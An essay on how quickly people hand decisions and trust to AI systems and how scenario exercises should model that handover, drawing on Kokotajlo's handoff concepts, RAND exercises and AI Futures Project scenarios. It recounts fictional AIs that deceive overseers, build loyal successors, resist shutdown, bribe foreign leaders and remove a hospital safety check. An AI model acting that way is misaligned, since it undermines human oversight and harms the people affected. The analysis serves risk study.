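# How quickly people would cede control to AI systems, and how scenario exercises should model it

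## What it means to cede control, and what a scenario exercise is

People cede control to an AI system when they let it make decisions, or hold power, that they can no longer overrule or take back in practice. Anyone who writes a detailed account of a future with advanced AI has to decide whether and when this happens. So does anyone who runs a scenario exercise, in which players take the roles of ministers, generals or company heads and respond to events as they unfold. The choice shapes most of the later events, because a government that debates every important decision runs different risks from one that approves whatever its AI proposes.

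A person's signature on a decision is weak evidence that they made it. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer with 25 years of experience, describes once drawing a firm line between professional work with AI and "vibe coding", which means accepting an AI's code without looking at it. That distinction has blurred. The AI keeps getting routine work right, so Willison no longer reviews all the code it writes, even for software that other people depend on. Willison compares the AI to another team in a large company. Engineers use that team's image-resizing service and read its source only when something breaks. But unlike the AI, a team has a reputation to lose and can answer for its mistakes. Each unchecked success also makes it more tempting to skip a check that would have caught a mistake.

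The large case is fictional and set in July 2028. A committee of American officials holds formal authority over a superintelligent AI, which is far more capable than any human. The AI negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee allows it. Members used to object to the AI's proposals, but each time it patiently explained their mistake and they came to agree, so objecting had only caused delay. They stopped objecting, though they still have the power to refuse.

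### Decision handoff and trust handoff

The committee appears in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a rough draft that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project posted for comment in March 2026. The draft retells an episode from *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in 2025. Kokotajlo uses the episode to illustrate *decision handoff*, which means letting AI systems decide on their own or with a human who approves whatever they recommend. He also gives a small example close to Willison's. He had just stopped choosing file structures and similar details, and instead gave the AI a general goal and accepted each suggestion unless a two-second glance showed something absurd.

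Decision handoff can happen even if the humans would win if they objected. Kokotajlo's analogy is a child king with a trusted grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's. If the king could still dismiss the vizier and govern without him, he has handed off decisions without ceding control.

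*Trust handoff* means putting AI systems in a position where they could do grave harm, so that people rely on them not to. In the small example, an AI wrote most of Kokotajlo's code, and its developer's security tests indicated that it could have planted vulnerabilities he would never notice, though it probably didn't. In the large one, again from *AI 2027*, thousands of copies of a single AI do a company's research, help run its network security and advise its leaders. The company has now asked them to design their successor. They appear loyal, but if they aren't, the company has lost, and possibly everyone else has too.

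Either handoff can happen without the other, but Kokotajlo takes trust handoff without decision handoff most seriously. In that case, companies and governments let AI run research and military systems, so it could seize power if it tried, but human leaders still argue with each other and give orders that the AI obeys. In the reverse case, AIs make all the important decisions, but other AIs and human monitors watch them so closely that a takeover attempt would fail. Kokotajlo finds that hard to imagine, so he tends to place decision handoff later than trust handoff, possibly much later.

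Trustworthiness also doesn't settle whether to hand decisions to an AI. Kokotajlo compares the choice to a charity's board hiring a chief executive. A candidate may be honest, follow every instruction and leave quietly when dismissed, but still have a taste for risk that would lead the charity in a direction the board never wanted. An AI could pass every test of loyalty and still be a bad choice to run a country for a similar reason.

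### Objections to the distinction

One reader of the draft saw little use in the two terms until reaching a late paragraph in which Kokotajlo predicts that powerful people will hand off trust too early and decisions too late. Kokotajlo answered that the terms also clear up a confusion in public debate. Critics say a company plans to hand over control to AI as soon as possible, and the company replies that the AI will stay in its data centre while humans make the important decisions. The company's reply can be true even if it has already put itself at the AI's mercy.

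A commenter called Onni argued that both terms were too vague. Kokotajlo describes an ideal world in which people never hand off trust because AIs somehow monitor each other. Yet the draft also describes, as one extreme *of* trust handoff, a system of diverse AIs from different companies that monitor each other and could do harm only if they all colluded. Without a clear line between the two, someone who says "never hand off trust" and someone who thinks it inevitable can't tell whether they disagree, and no one can show that a prediction of trust handoff by a given year was wrong. Onni also worried about a rhetorical trick, perhaps unconscious, in which a person defends the safe claim that an automated economy *could* turn on its owners and then returns to the bold claim that a reckless handover is coming.

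Kokotajlo denied that the concepts are unfalsifiable, agreed that they should be easier to measure, and asked for better ones. Onni suggested describing the reverse: how much oversight people keep, how well they have designed checks and balances, and how far power is concentrated in one AI rather than spread among several competing ones.

The objection is a bigger problem for trust handoff than for decision handoff. In the vizier analogy, the test is whose views predict the outcome. A committee could apply this test to itself by having members write down what they favour before they see the AI's recommendation. Suppose they then approve all 100 recommendations, 90 of which agreed with their notes. The perfect approval rate is uninformative, since they would also approve good advice every time. The committee would need to examine the ten cases where members changed their minds, to see whether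 an argument persuaded them or they approved only out of habit. Trust handoff leaves no equivalent record. Whether it has happened depends on what an AI could do if it tried, so the evidence has to come from attempts to find out, such as the security tests in Kokotajlo's small example.

Onni also complained that the terms turn a matter of degree into an event. Kokotajlo had conceded in the draft that both handoffs are spectra, and that he treated them as yes-or-no only for convenience. Onni doubted that anyone will ever make a decision that feels like handing off trust *now*. Later work connected with the same group is closer to Onni's view. The post *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, whose contributors guess that AI companies won't hand over control deliberately. Instead, companies will keep scaling up their systems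 until humans are too slow to follow what is going on, at which point the handover has happened in practice. The contributors consider this worse than a planned handover.

Some handovers of control can be dated, at least small ones. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), Justin McCarthy of the software firm StrongDM set out the rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that this team builds security infrastructure and regards human review as an obstacle. An exercise therefore needs to allow for people ceding control both by written rule and by slow drift, as in the Willison example.

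Onni's best argument compared AIs to employees. A company's staff could ruin it if they all decided to, and boards and shareholders spend little time watching them, yet nobody describes this as shareholders handing off trust to the workforce. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and said it left him dissatisfied with his own proposal. The analogy shows that the ability to do harm is too broad a criterion when used alone, since it would cover most of working life. But employees have separate interests, and most of them lose something if the company fails, whereas thousands of copies of one AI may share a flaw or an aim. The analogy holds better for a mixed population of competing AIs, which is presumably why Onni wanted to track concentration.

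Another commenter asked about a president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on briefings prepared by an AI. The commenter called this "epistemic handoff" and thought it looked a lot like disguised decision handoff. Nobody replied in the thread. The commenter seems right by Kokotajlo's own test: if the president's decisions can be predicted better from the briefings than from the president's convictions, the AI is in the vizier's position. This case may even be harder to notice, because the treaty committee sees a recommendation it could reject, while the president may never learn that an option was left out. Human advisers have always had some of this power, so much depends on whether the president has a second source and uses it.

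One commenter equated trust handoff with giving up on control, and thought it could be right even when there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo replied that the draft allows for that, but that a developer might make no effort to control a weak AI today, and this wouldn't count as trust handoff, which starts only when the AI is capable of doing damage.

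### Five levels of authority

In an exercise, a facilitator has to write down what changed between one turn and the next. A five-point scale of authority levels works better for this than the term "handoff", which is too coarse.

| Level | Arrangement | A programmer's code | A treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A human decides alone | The programmer writes it unaided | Diplomats negotiate and ministers decide, without AI |
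| 1 | The AI advises | The AI suggests a fix and the programmer writes it | Ministers read an AI's analysis, then instruct their diplomats |
| 2 | The AI recommends and a human approves | The AI writes a change, which waits for the programmer's consent | The AI negotiates a text, which binds nobody until the committee signs |
| 3 | The AI acts and a human can veto | The change goes live unless the programmer stops it | The text takes effect in a week unless the committee objects |
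| 4 | The AI acts with no practical veto | Changes go live faster than anyone can inspect or undo them | The terms enforce themselves through systems that nobody can switch off |

Researchers have used such ladders for decades. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), a study of AI agents in cars, arrived at almost the same five steps. Its top step is "System performs task", which a driver may well be able to interrupt. Level 4 in the table is stricter because it requires that nobody can stop the AI in practice, whatever the rules allow. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) put a similar scale to 448 software developers. The median answer for how much autonomy they would accept was the equivalent of level 2, and 16% of answers accepted full automation. Those answers concerned letting the AI proceed without approval, so they don't show that anyone would accept being unable to intervene.

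*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a much less capable one run unattended on a simple task. In a scenario exercise, an announcement that the AI has improved therefore shouldn't automatically change anyone's level of authority. That level should change only when someone changes it or fails to notice it changing.

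Level 2 needs the most care, because it covers both a real decision and a rubber stamp. Feng and colleagues raise the problem of meaningless approvals for agents whose users act only as approvers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out levels for security work, takes a hard line: an operator who can't meet the conditions for an informed approval is not oversight and shouldn't count as such. The useful word here is deference, which means following an AI's recommendation without an independent check that could change the outcome. Where the approver always defers, an arrangement that is level 2 on paper works like level 3, with a veto that exists and goes unused. If refusal would come too late to matter, it works like level 4. Facilitators should note both the paper level and the working one. (Deference is a separate matter from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's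 advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Someone can defer to an AI that is right.)

The scale doesn't measure trust handoff, since an AI that only advises, at level 1, may also run the security of the network it sits on. The president's briefings would also count as level 1, even if they completely determined the decision. Older research on automation addressed this second problem by grading information gathering separately from choice and action, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) draws on that scheme. A facilitator can apply the same idea by asking each player where the facts came from.

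### Speed, extent and reversibility

"How quickly would people hand over?" runs together three questions that can have very different answers.

Speed is the time a given kind of decision takes to move from one level to another. StrongDM's rule could change the level for code review as soon as the staff followed it, while Willison's habits loosened gradually as the tools improved. Neither case is easy to apply to treaties. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of a task that bear on whether to delegate it, including how easily someone can verify the result. Automated tests can catch a good deal of bad code within minutes, but a treaty's flaws may take ten years to appear.

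Extent is how many decisions have moved, how important they are and whose they were. A government might let AI order its office supplies at level 3 and keep it at level 1 for nuclear weapons, so a single number for the whole country would mean little. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes a similar point about AI companies, which could defer fully on some tasks while keeping tight control on others. (Redwood uses "deference" for something larger than the definition above. In its full form, people have no working control over the AI and trust it with everything, including strategy and the design of its successors.)

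People often confuse two parts of reversibility: whether anyone can undo a particular action, and whether people can take back the authority they gave the AI. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the first as a property of the action, separate from authority, which concerns who must consent under the approval rules. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it. A manager can't unsend yesterday's email but can revoke the AI's access to the mailbox today. Conversely, a firm may be able to correct any single price its AI sets but have nobody left who knows how to set prices.

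That second kind of loss is easy to miss. The post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AIs might one day hand decisions back, and that people shouldn't dismantle their decision-making institutions in the meantime. A commenter replied that keeping the institutions wouldn't be enough, because people hand over the difficult decisions first, and they built their judgement by making those decisions. An institution can still exist after its members have lost the ability to do the work, and their reviews of the AI's proposals might go on sounding competent for years.

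Delegating to AI, even extensively, does not by itself amount to a permanent loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They reserve "permanent human disempowerment" for a world in which no realistic route back remains. An exercise that ends with AI running most of the government shows that the players handed over a great deal of control, but not whether they could have taken it back. To test that, the facilitator has to let someone try.

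### Forecasts, scenarios, exercises and recommendations

A forecast states what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability and a date, so that events can prove it wrong. A scenario is a step-by-step account of one way events could go from stated starting points, and it can be useful even if its author thinks it unlikely. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, offers five scenarios, which can't all come true, as starting points for testing policies. They range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

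A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session in which people play decision-makers and respond to a scenario as it unfolds, so part of the story is undecided when the session begins. A recommendation states what people ought to do.

One document can belong to more than one of these kinds, which causes confusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered *AI 2027* as both a scenario and a forecast, and added an appendix to remind readers that it isn't a recommendation. The AI Futures Project presented *AI 2040* as a scenario of what should happen rather than what will. If *AI 2027* describes a handover, readers can ask for evidence that people would behave that way. For a handover in *AI 2040*, it is more useful to ask whether people would be wise to do it. In a tabletop exercise, readers first need to ask whether the players chose the handover or the facilitator wrote it into the story beforehand.

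## Deciding what to assume and what to leave open

A facilitator has to write part of the story in advance so that players have events to respond to. A premise is anything the facilitator asks players to accept so that they can work out its consequences. Suppose an exercise opens in 2029, with an AI balancing a country's electricity grid and a ministry that stopped checking its decisions a year ago. The player acting as energy minister objects that no ministry would do that. The objection may well be correct, but if the group spends its two hours debating it, nobody finds out whether the ministry could still run the grid by hand, which may have been the reason for holding the exercise.

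### The instruction not to dispute the scenario

Organisers usually deal with this by telling players not to dispute the scenario. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers its *CTEP Exercise Brief Slide Deck Template* (2020) to organisations that run their own exercises. The template's "Assumptions & Artificialities" slide tells players that "The exercise scenario is plausible, and events occur as they are presented." CISA's *Higher Education Active Threat CTEP Situation Manual* (2021) uses the same wording and also tells players to expect varying viewpoints and even disagreements, so they can argue about how to respond but not about what happened.

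Military wargamers say that players who break this rule "fight the scenario". Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, describes them objecting to the story line or to the forces on each side as a hedge in case they lose. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) explains that a game works only while its players accept its limits, and that a "spoil-sport" who refuses can ruin it for the others. Written scenarios need some of the same acceptance, and the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) asks policymakers to suspend disbelief to some extent because no single scenario will match the real future.

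Senior players pose a particular risk to a game's design. Downes-Martin (2012), in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, recalls a retired three-star officer who redesigned a game during play and seriously damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had commissioned it. Downes-Martin recommends recruiting senior players early, explaining the design to them, adopting their good ideas at that stage, and replacing anyone who then won't play the game as designed.

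CISA's instruction protects a weak premise as well as a sound one. It combines two requests. An exercise needs players to accept that "events occur as they are presented", which is a rule of play. But "the scenario is plausible" is a claim about the world that players may be well placed to judge, and the exercise would run just as well if they privately thought it false. The UK government's *Exercising Best Practice* (2025) describes the stress test, a type of exercise meant to challenge the *players'* planning assumptions. The organisers' assumptions should be challenged too, though probably not in the middle of a turn.

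Weuve and colleagues describe several scenario flaws that can go unnoticed during play. The designer may have fixed the outcome, perhaps unintentionally, so that a player who tries to win breaks the game. The scenario may leave out realistic options when its objectives don't require it, or controllers may make rulings that nobody writes down. They accept restrictions that serve the objectives, so a game meant to test military options can leave out diplomacy, even if diplomacy would normally come first. They also observe that when players push back because a game doesn't fit their preconceptions, the cause is often poor communication between staff and players. Objections are therefore worth recording even when the facilitator overrules them.

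Rubel describes a war game in which an unrealistic premise spoiled the conclusion. In 2000 the US Naval War College's annual Global War Game put its players on the brink of a war in which they had to act fast to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly. They made quick, aggressive decisions, which let the players commanding the forces strike first and win a smashing victory. The verdict afterwards was that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel considers that verdict invalid because the leadership had behaved so unrealistically. In effect, the organisers had credited the network with results that depended on their own assumption of quick political approval.

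An AI exercise could easily repeat this mistake. If the facilitator rules that ministers approve the AI's proposals within minutes, the country with the AI will outpace its rivals, and someone will conclude that governments must delegate or lose. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that scenarios make unstated assumptions about authority, including who may decide, who can override whom, and which actors comply without enforcement. Players are more likely to miss these assumptions than an obvious one such as "superintelligence exists", and assumptions about authority may matter more in an exercise about ceding control.

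### The arithmetic of a premise

A group that accepts a premise can reach conclusions of the form "if this happened, that would probably follow". Rubel calls the knowledge from war games conditional. At best it indicates what might happen in a situation and which causes might lead to which effects.

An invented example shows how much this leaves out. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.4 probability that AI capable of running most of a government's work will exist by some date. If it does, the analyst puts the probability that officials defer to it at 0.5. If both happen, the probability of disaster is 0.7. The contribution of this path to the overall risk is

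0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14

A colleague agrees about the technology and about the danger, but thinks officials would defer with a probability of only 0.1. The colleague's figure is

0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.028

which is one-fifth as large. Now both attend an exercise whose facilitator stipulates that the AI exists and that officials defer to it. The session ends in disaster, and both find the story convincing. They should leave exactly as far apart as they arrived, because all the play concerned the last number and their disagreement is about the middle one.

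Even the last number gets only modest support. Seven disasters in ten runs wouldn't establish a probability of 0.7, because the same few people wrote the scenario and ruled on the moves each time. Rubel also warns that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake, partly because they don't have to worry about what happens after the game.

The probability of disaster also depends on why officials defer. It might be 0.2 if they began to defer after years of tests that could have exposed a bad system, and 0.9 if they did so in a panic because a rival was ahead. If a facilitator stipulates deference without any history, the players have to supply one, and they may each supply a different one.

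The total risk is higher than 0.14, because things can also go badly when officials keep deciding for themselves, for instance if they are too slow to stop an attack. If the probability of disaster in that case is 0.2, the first analyst has to add 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of 0.18 from worlds with capable AI. The colleague adds 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.072, for a total of 0.10. Cutting the probability of deference to a fifth therefore cuts the total by a bit less than half. An exercise that follows only the path with deference can make the danger seem likelier than it is and refusing to defer seem safer than it is.

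### Three ways to treat deference

A designer can stipulate deference, leave it to the players, or set it differently from one run to the next.

| Treatment | Question it suits | What the facilitator has to supply | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulate it | Once officials defer, what happens, and can they recover? | An account of how the deference came about | Whether officials would defer |
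| Let players decide | Would people in these roles defer, and what would change their minds? | A workable way to refuse, with believable costs either way | What would have happened had they chosen otherwise |
| Vary it across runs | How much does the outcome depend on deference? | Several runs that are otherwise alike | How likely each setting is |

The electricity ministry should stipulate that its staff have ceded control of the grid to AI. They want to know whether they could take it back, and they can find that out without settling whether they would ever have ceded it. The report of the session should then list deference as an assumption, not a finding.

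Leaving the choice to players is hard because a facilitator can take it away without meaning to. If every minister who rejects the AI's advice loses the next turn, the players will soon learn to accept it, and their acceptance will reflect the facilitator's rulings. Players who know that the session is about the dangers of AI may instead treat every recommendation as a trap. Either way, the exercise shows how these people behave under these rules, which may not be how a real cabinet would behave.

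Rubel's approach to studying how wars end offers a useful model for varying assumptions across runs. A designer can script the enemy leadership, including its members' personal inclinations and who influences whom. Umpires then judge events strictly within that script, and later games use a different one. A designer could do the same with a committee that decides whether to approve the AI's recommendations. In one run its members check every recommendation against a second source, in another they check one in ten, and in a third they have stopped checking. The scenario, the AI's abilities and the umpire should stay the same, and ideally the players should be comparable. With only one run of each kind, a forceful personality among the players could easily account for any difference in results.

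A facilitator can also combine treatments in one session. The players first choose how much authority to grant, and the facilitator then announces that their successors have granted more, regardless of what the players chose. This works as long as the notes record the players' choice separately from the facilitator's announcement.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND, an American research institute, assumed a loss of control and then asked what a government would need. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The scenario is part of the Day After AGI series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

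Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. The format takes 10 to 16 players, and these runs had 14, 13, 12 and 11. The players formed a simulated Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The third group had only one official, while the fourth was made up entirely of officials.

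RAND set the scenario 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that technology and world politics had otherwise barely changed. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, so nobody knows their goals.

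The players decided what to advise the president. They discussed whom to suspect, which systems to shut down, whether to retaliate and whether to work with China. RAND had developed both turns beforehand, so nothing the players advised in the first turn could keep the agents from spreading in the second.

The players' advice depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw an act of war that called for an assertive response, including moves to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate with China at once to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and work with it in the same week, so players in every run wanted faster ways to trace an attack. They also looked for steps that made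 sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down infected machines selectively but doubted that the government could do it, partly because private companies own most of the systems and some come from abroad. In the second turn, every group looked for ways to strike back at the agents, from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also wanted backups for critical infrastructure and a back channel to China. Two groups discussed the public's role and couldn't agree on it. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

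RAND's evidence is a record of what participants said. Notetakers wrote down the discussion, and RAND analysts picked out the recurring issues. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs. By Rubel's standard, an event whose only data are participants' remarks isn't truly a war game. That matters little for RAND's purpose, which was to list the questions, capabilities and plans that a government would wish it had prepared. Four groups with different backgrounds found similar gaps, which is decent support for such a list.

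These exercises don't support any view about how people come to lose control of AI, because the agents are already loose when the first turn begins. No player had given them access, approved a deployment without proper scrutiny or ignored a warning. The agents could have got loose through a laboratory accident, a theft, or years in which operators stopped checking what their agents did, and the scenario leaves this open. In the invented sum, the exercises are relevant to what might reduce the 0.7. Smith and colleagues don't claim more. They chose to start with a crisis because they expect US policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises. In some runs the facilitator also asked players what could have prevented the events, but the players were giving opinions that nobody had to act on under pressure.

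In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would itself require AI, and wanted plans to develop and deploy it rapidly. The report doesn't say how much authority they would have given it. A third turn could test this by offering the committee a defensive AI that works much better if it can disconnect networks without waiting for approval. The committee would have to choose between level 2, where a human approves each action, and level 3, where a human can only veto. RAND plans to rerun the scenario under new conditions, such as giving players a fast way to trace the attack, and could also vary how much authority a defensive AI has.

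### Scenario sets that vary adoption

Written scenarios are easier to vary than exercises because nobody has to assemble a committee for each one. The Government Office for Science built its five scenarios for 2030 from six uncertainties and scored each from 1 to 5. One of the six, adoption, covers both how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | How much people leave to AI |
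|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | AI often has limited access and autonomy |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | AI often has significant access and autonomy, mostly in digital industries |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | Humans stay "in the loop" for most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | Humans are out of the loop for most tasks and override AI less and less |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | Humans almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand |

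Scenario pairs are most valuable when AI is equally capable in both. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do the same work, but people use it differently. Law, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep humans involved in Augmented Growth, while economic pressure pushes them out in Transformation Economy. Reading both gives policymakers reason not to assume that people will defer to AI simply because it improves.

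Readers can't attribute the difference in outcomes to autonomy alone, because other scores in the comparison change along with adoption. The adoption score is also a poor measure of deference, because it combines how widely AI is used with how much authority it has. For example, Take-Off scores lower on adoption than Transformation Economy even though its officials rubber-stamp more.

The larger gap is that no scenario combines capability of 3 or more with adoption below 4, so the colleague who put deference at 0.1 would not find the world they expect among the scenarios. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would lead to more adoption, and that legal, organisational and cultural barriers might prevent this. It also left out any intervention by the UK government, so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios. That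 is sensible, but it removes one of the main ways a country might decide to keep people in charge.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) developed its five scenarios differently. It chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether about 20 countries, including the US and China, have signed a binding safety agreement. The possible answers form 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and then revised the stories with help from outside experts.

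The Centre considered including "quick AI uptake", defined as more than a billion weekly users, among the nine, but dropped it, reasoning that uptake depends largely on other factors, such as capability and competition between developers. That is reasonable for a count of users, but a billion people could use AI every week and still make their own decisions. None of the factors the Centre lists measures how much authority people give AI.

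The stories do differ in this respect, as CFG's lists of baseline assumptions show. In Plateau, where AI stops improving much, companies take years to build it into complex work. In Big AI, agents can carry out long tasks, but humans have to oversee them because they aren't perfectly reliable. CFG helpfully states these assumptions openly, so readers can dispute them. But in both stories, people are cautious because of the AI's shortcomings. The more important question for ceding control is whether people would keep supervising an AI that rarely made mistakes.

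Neither organisation attached probabilities to its scenarios, and how often an outcome appears in them doesn't show how likely it is. Three of the five UK scenarios have high adoption, but this doesn't make high adoption 60% likely. The Centre left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, cause no large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, and said it didn't consider such worlds unlikely.

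A facilitator who bases an exercise on either set should therefore write at least one more scenario, in which AI is as capable as in Take-Off but officials still check its work. The facilitator would have to explain what resources the checking requires, who provides them, and why officials haven't stopped checking.

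## How published scenarios depict the handover

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has published three detailed scenarios in which people hand power to AI systems. *AI 2027* (April 2025) has two endings. "What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control" (early 2026) replays the same year as *AI 2027* under different assumptions. The third, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026, and Axios described it in *First look* (2026) as a prescription to "slow everything down".

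For each handover, a published scenario either gives the people involved a reason to consent that could persuade someone in their position, or only reports that they agreed. In the second case, the consent is assumed rather than argued for, and anyone who copies that step into an exercise should label it as a premise.

### The authors' own timing estimates

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was roughly the most likely year for AGI to arrive. The most likely year can fall well before the median, the date by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. At publication, their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. The early 2026 scenario kept the 2027 dates mainly so that readers could compare the two stories.

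*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing. Replying to readers' comments on the launch in July 2026, a team member gave a personal median of 2028 or 2029, wasn't sure which, and said a fuller reassessment would follow. These figures don't all refer to the same milestone, since AGI comes before superintelligence. They show that the team still expects very powerful AI within a few years, though later than a reader of *AI 2027* might suppose.

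### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They scrapped the story and started again many times. They first wrote the ending in which the US keeps racing, then a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. They found the hopeful ending harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a bad position.

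The first transfer of authority in the scenario is tiny. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito but ask the user to confirm the purchase. According to a footnote, most people are reluctant at first to let an agent buy things without oversight, but over the next few years automatic approval of small purchases becomes normal as the agents prove reliable. On the five-point scale, shoppers move from level 2, where they approve each purchase, to level 3, where they can only step in. The scenario gives a reason for this consent, though briefly. Someone who receives the wrong burrito loses little and finds out the same evening, so agents can easily build a good record and users can easily check it.

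The large handovers take place inside OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the AI race. It uses each AI to help build the next because it wants to beat both China and its American competitors. Few people are in a position to object. In early 2027, the inner circle is 200 employees and 50 government officials, and only ten of the employees work on alignment, which means giving an AI the aims its developers intend. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts don't intervene because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. By September, OpenBrain has asked an AI called Agent-4 to design its successor, Agent-5.

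The two endings diverge when staff find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. In the racing ending, OpenBrain keeps using it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that Agent-4 then needs only about two months, from October to December 2027, to produce an Agent-5 that serves Agent-4. Agent-5 is a superb adviser, and during 2028, officials who fear falling behind China let it into the economy and the armed forces. In 2030, the AIs kill almost everyone.

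In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models. The last of these, Safer-4, follows a written specification that requires it to obey the Oversight Committee, the treaty committee that has stopped objecting by July 2028. AI 2027 gives a believable account of this silence, since the members gave up only after losing every earlier argument.

Officials behave in much the same way in both endings, even though the AI in the racing ending is deceiving them. In each, they receive advice they can't fault and come to rely on it. The AI's loyalty differs between the endings, but the officials' willingness to defer hardly does, so comparing the endings can't show how much the outcome depends on that willingness. People survive in the other ending because OpenBrain switched off a dangerous AI in 2027, before the habit of deferring had set in. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI,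 describes this ending in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) as more of a hail mary pass than a strategy.

### When superhuman AIs compete for control

The second scenario began as a project in a research training programme, with help from the AI Futures Project team. It changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only a month behind, and Agent-4 fights back when it expects to be shut down. The scenario also lists a larger role for AI persuasion and manipulation as a minor change, but this matters for the handover, since much of the handover depends on AIs persuading leaders.

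In May and June 2027, some executives want more time to fix their products, but they lose to others who argue that whoever sells first will attract the revenue and investment. Companies release agents that can do most software engineering. A hospital network lets NeuroMorph's AI, Neuro-2, update the software that dispenses medicines. To make the system faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that staff rarely trigger, and four patients in intensive care die. The scenario gives the executives' reasons in some detail, but none for the hospital network, which apparently allowed the change without anyone testing it under heavy load.

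People then take authority back, which discussions of handover tend to leave out. NeuroMorph withdraws Neuro-2, protests break out in several states, and Congress requires companies to submit their best models for testing. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo in which researchers warn about Agent-4. The president orders Elaris's AI and Agent-4 to test each other. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the White House decides it can't run an AI that is more likely than not misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down even though the US might lose its lead over China. In this story, people will give up a lot to withdraw authority once they have seen deaths or a leaked warning.

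China's leading company, DeepCent, is also wary of Agent-4. It obtains a stolen copy and freezes it in late October, partly for fear of sabotage. It is far less cautious with its own AI, Deep-1, which by early October handles security, writes the training code and chooses the experiments. The scenario presents this arrangement as already in place, so readers never learn who agreed to it or whether anyone objected.

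The fastest handover begins on 5 November 2027, when Agent-4 arranges a leak of its weights, the files needed to run it, and writes to leaders in several dozen countries. It concedes that they have reason not to trust it but argues that they should trust the US even less, because American superintelligence would make every other country a client state. It promises to let them see all its work and switch it off at any time. It also mentions personal and political gain to leaders who seem open to temptation. The US responds by offering 15% of its AI computing power to countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and cautiously start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks.

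The scenario gives better reasons for consent at this first step than at any other. Regardless of how gullible it is, a government could reject the American offer because accepting it would mean depending on the US for access.

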